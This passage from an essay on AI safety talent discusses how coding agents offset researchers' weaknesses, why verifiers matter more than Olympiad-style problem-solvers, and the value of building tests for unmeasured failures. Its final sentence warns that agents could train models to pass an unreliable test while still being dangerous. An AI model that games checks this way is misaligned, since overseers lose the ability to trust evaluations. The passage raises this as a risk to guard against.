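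Agents can also make up for a gifted person's weaknesses. Nadia, the number theorist with little engineering experience, could now have an agent write much of her code. If her inexperience had been halving her output, as it could in Shockley's model, her output would double. But she would still need to know enough to notice when the agent's experiment was wrong. The employers who spoke to MATS said experienced engineers get much more out of AI tools than junior ones, who often accept bad code without questioning it. These employers also expected to need fewer junior people for routine technical work.

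For now, automation probably lowers the value of people who are exceptional mainly at solving problems that others have defined, and raises the value of those who are exceptional at finding problems and checking answers. In Skade's terms, agents can supply plenty of candidate ideas, but good verifiers are scarce. This weakens the case for recruiting from lists of Olympiad medallists, since a medal is evidence of skill at solving problems set by others.

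One of the most useful things a gifted person could do is create a test for a failure that nobody can yet measure. Agents could then search for a fix at about $4 an hour each. The test would have to be very reliable, because otherwise the agents might train models to pass it while still being dangerous.
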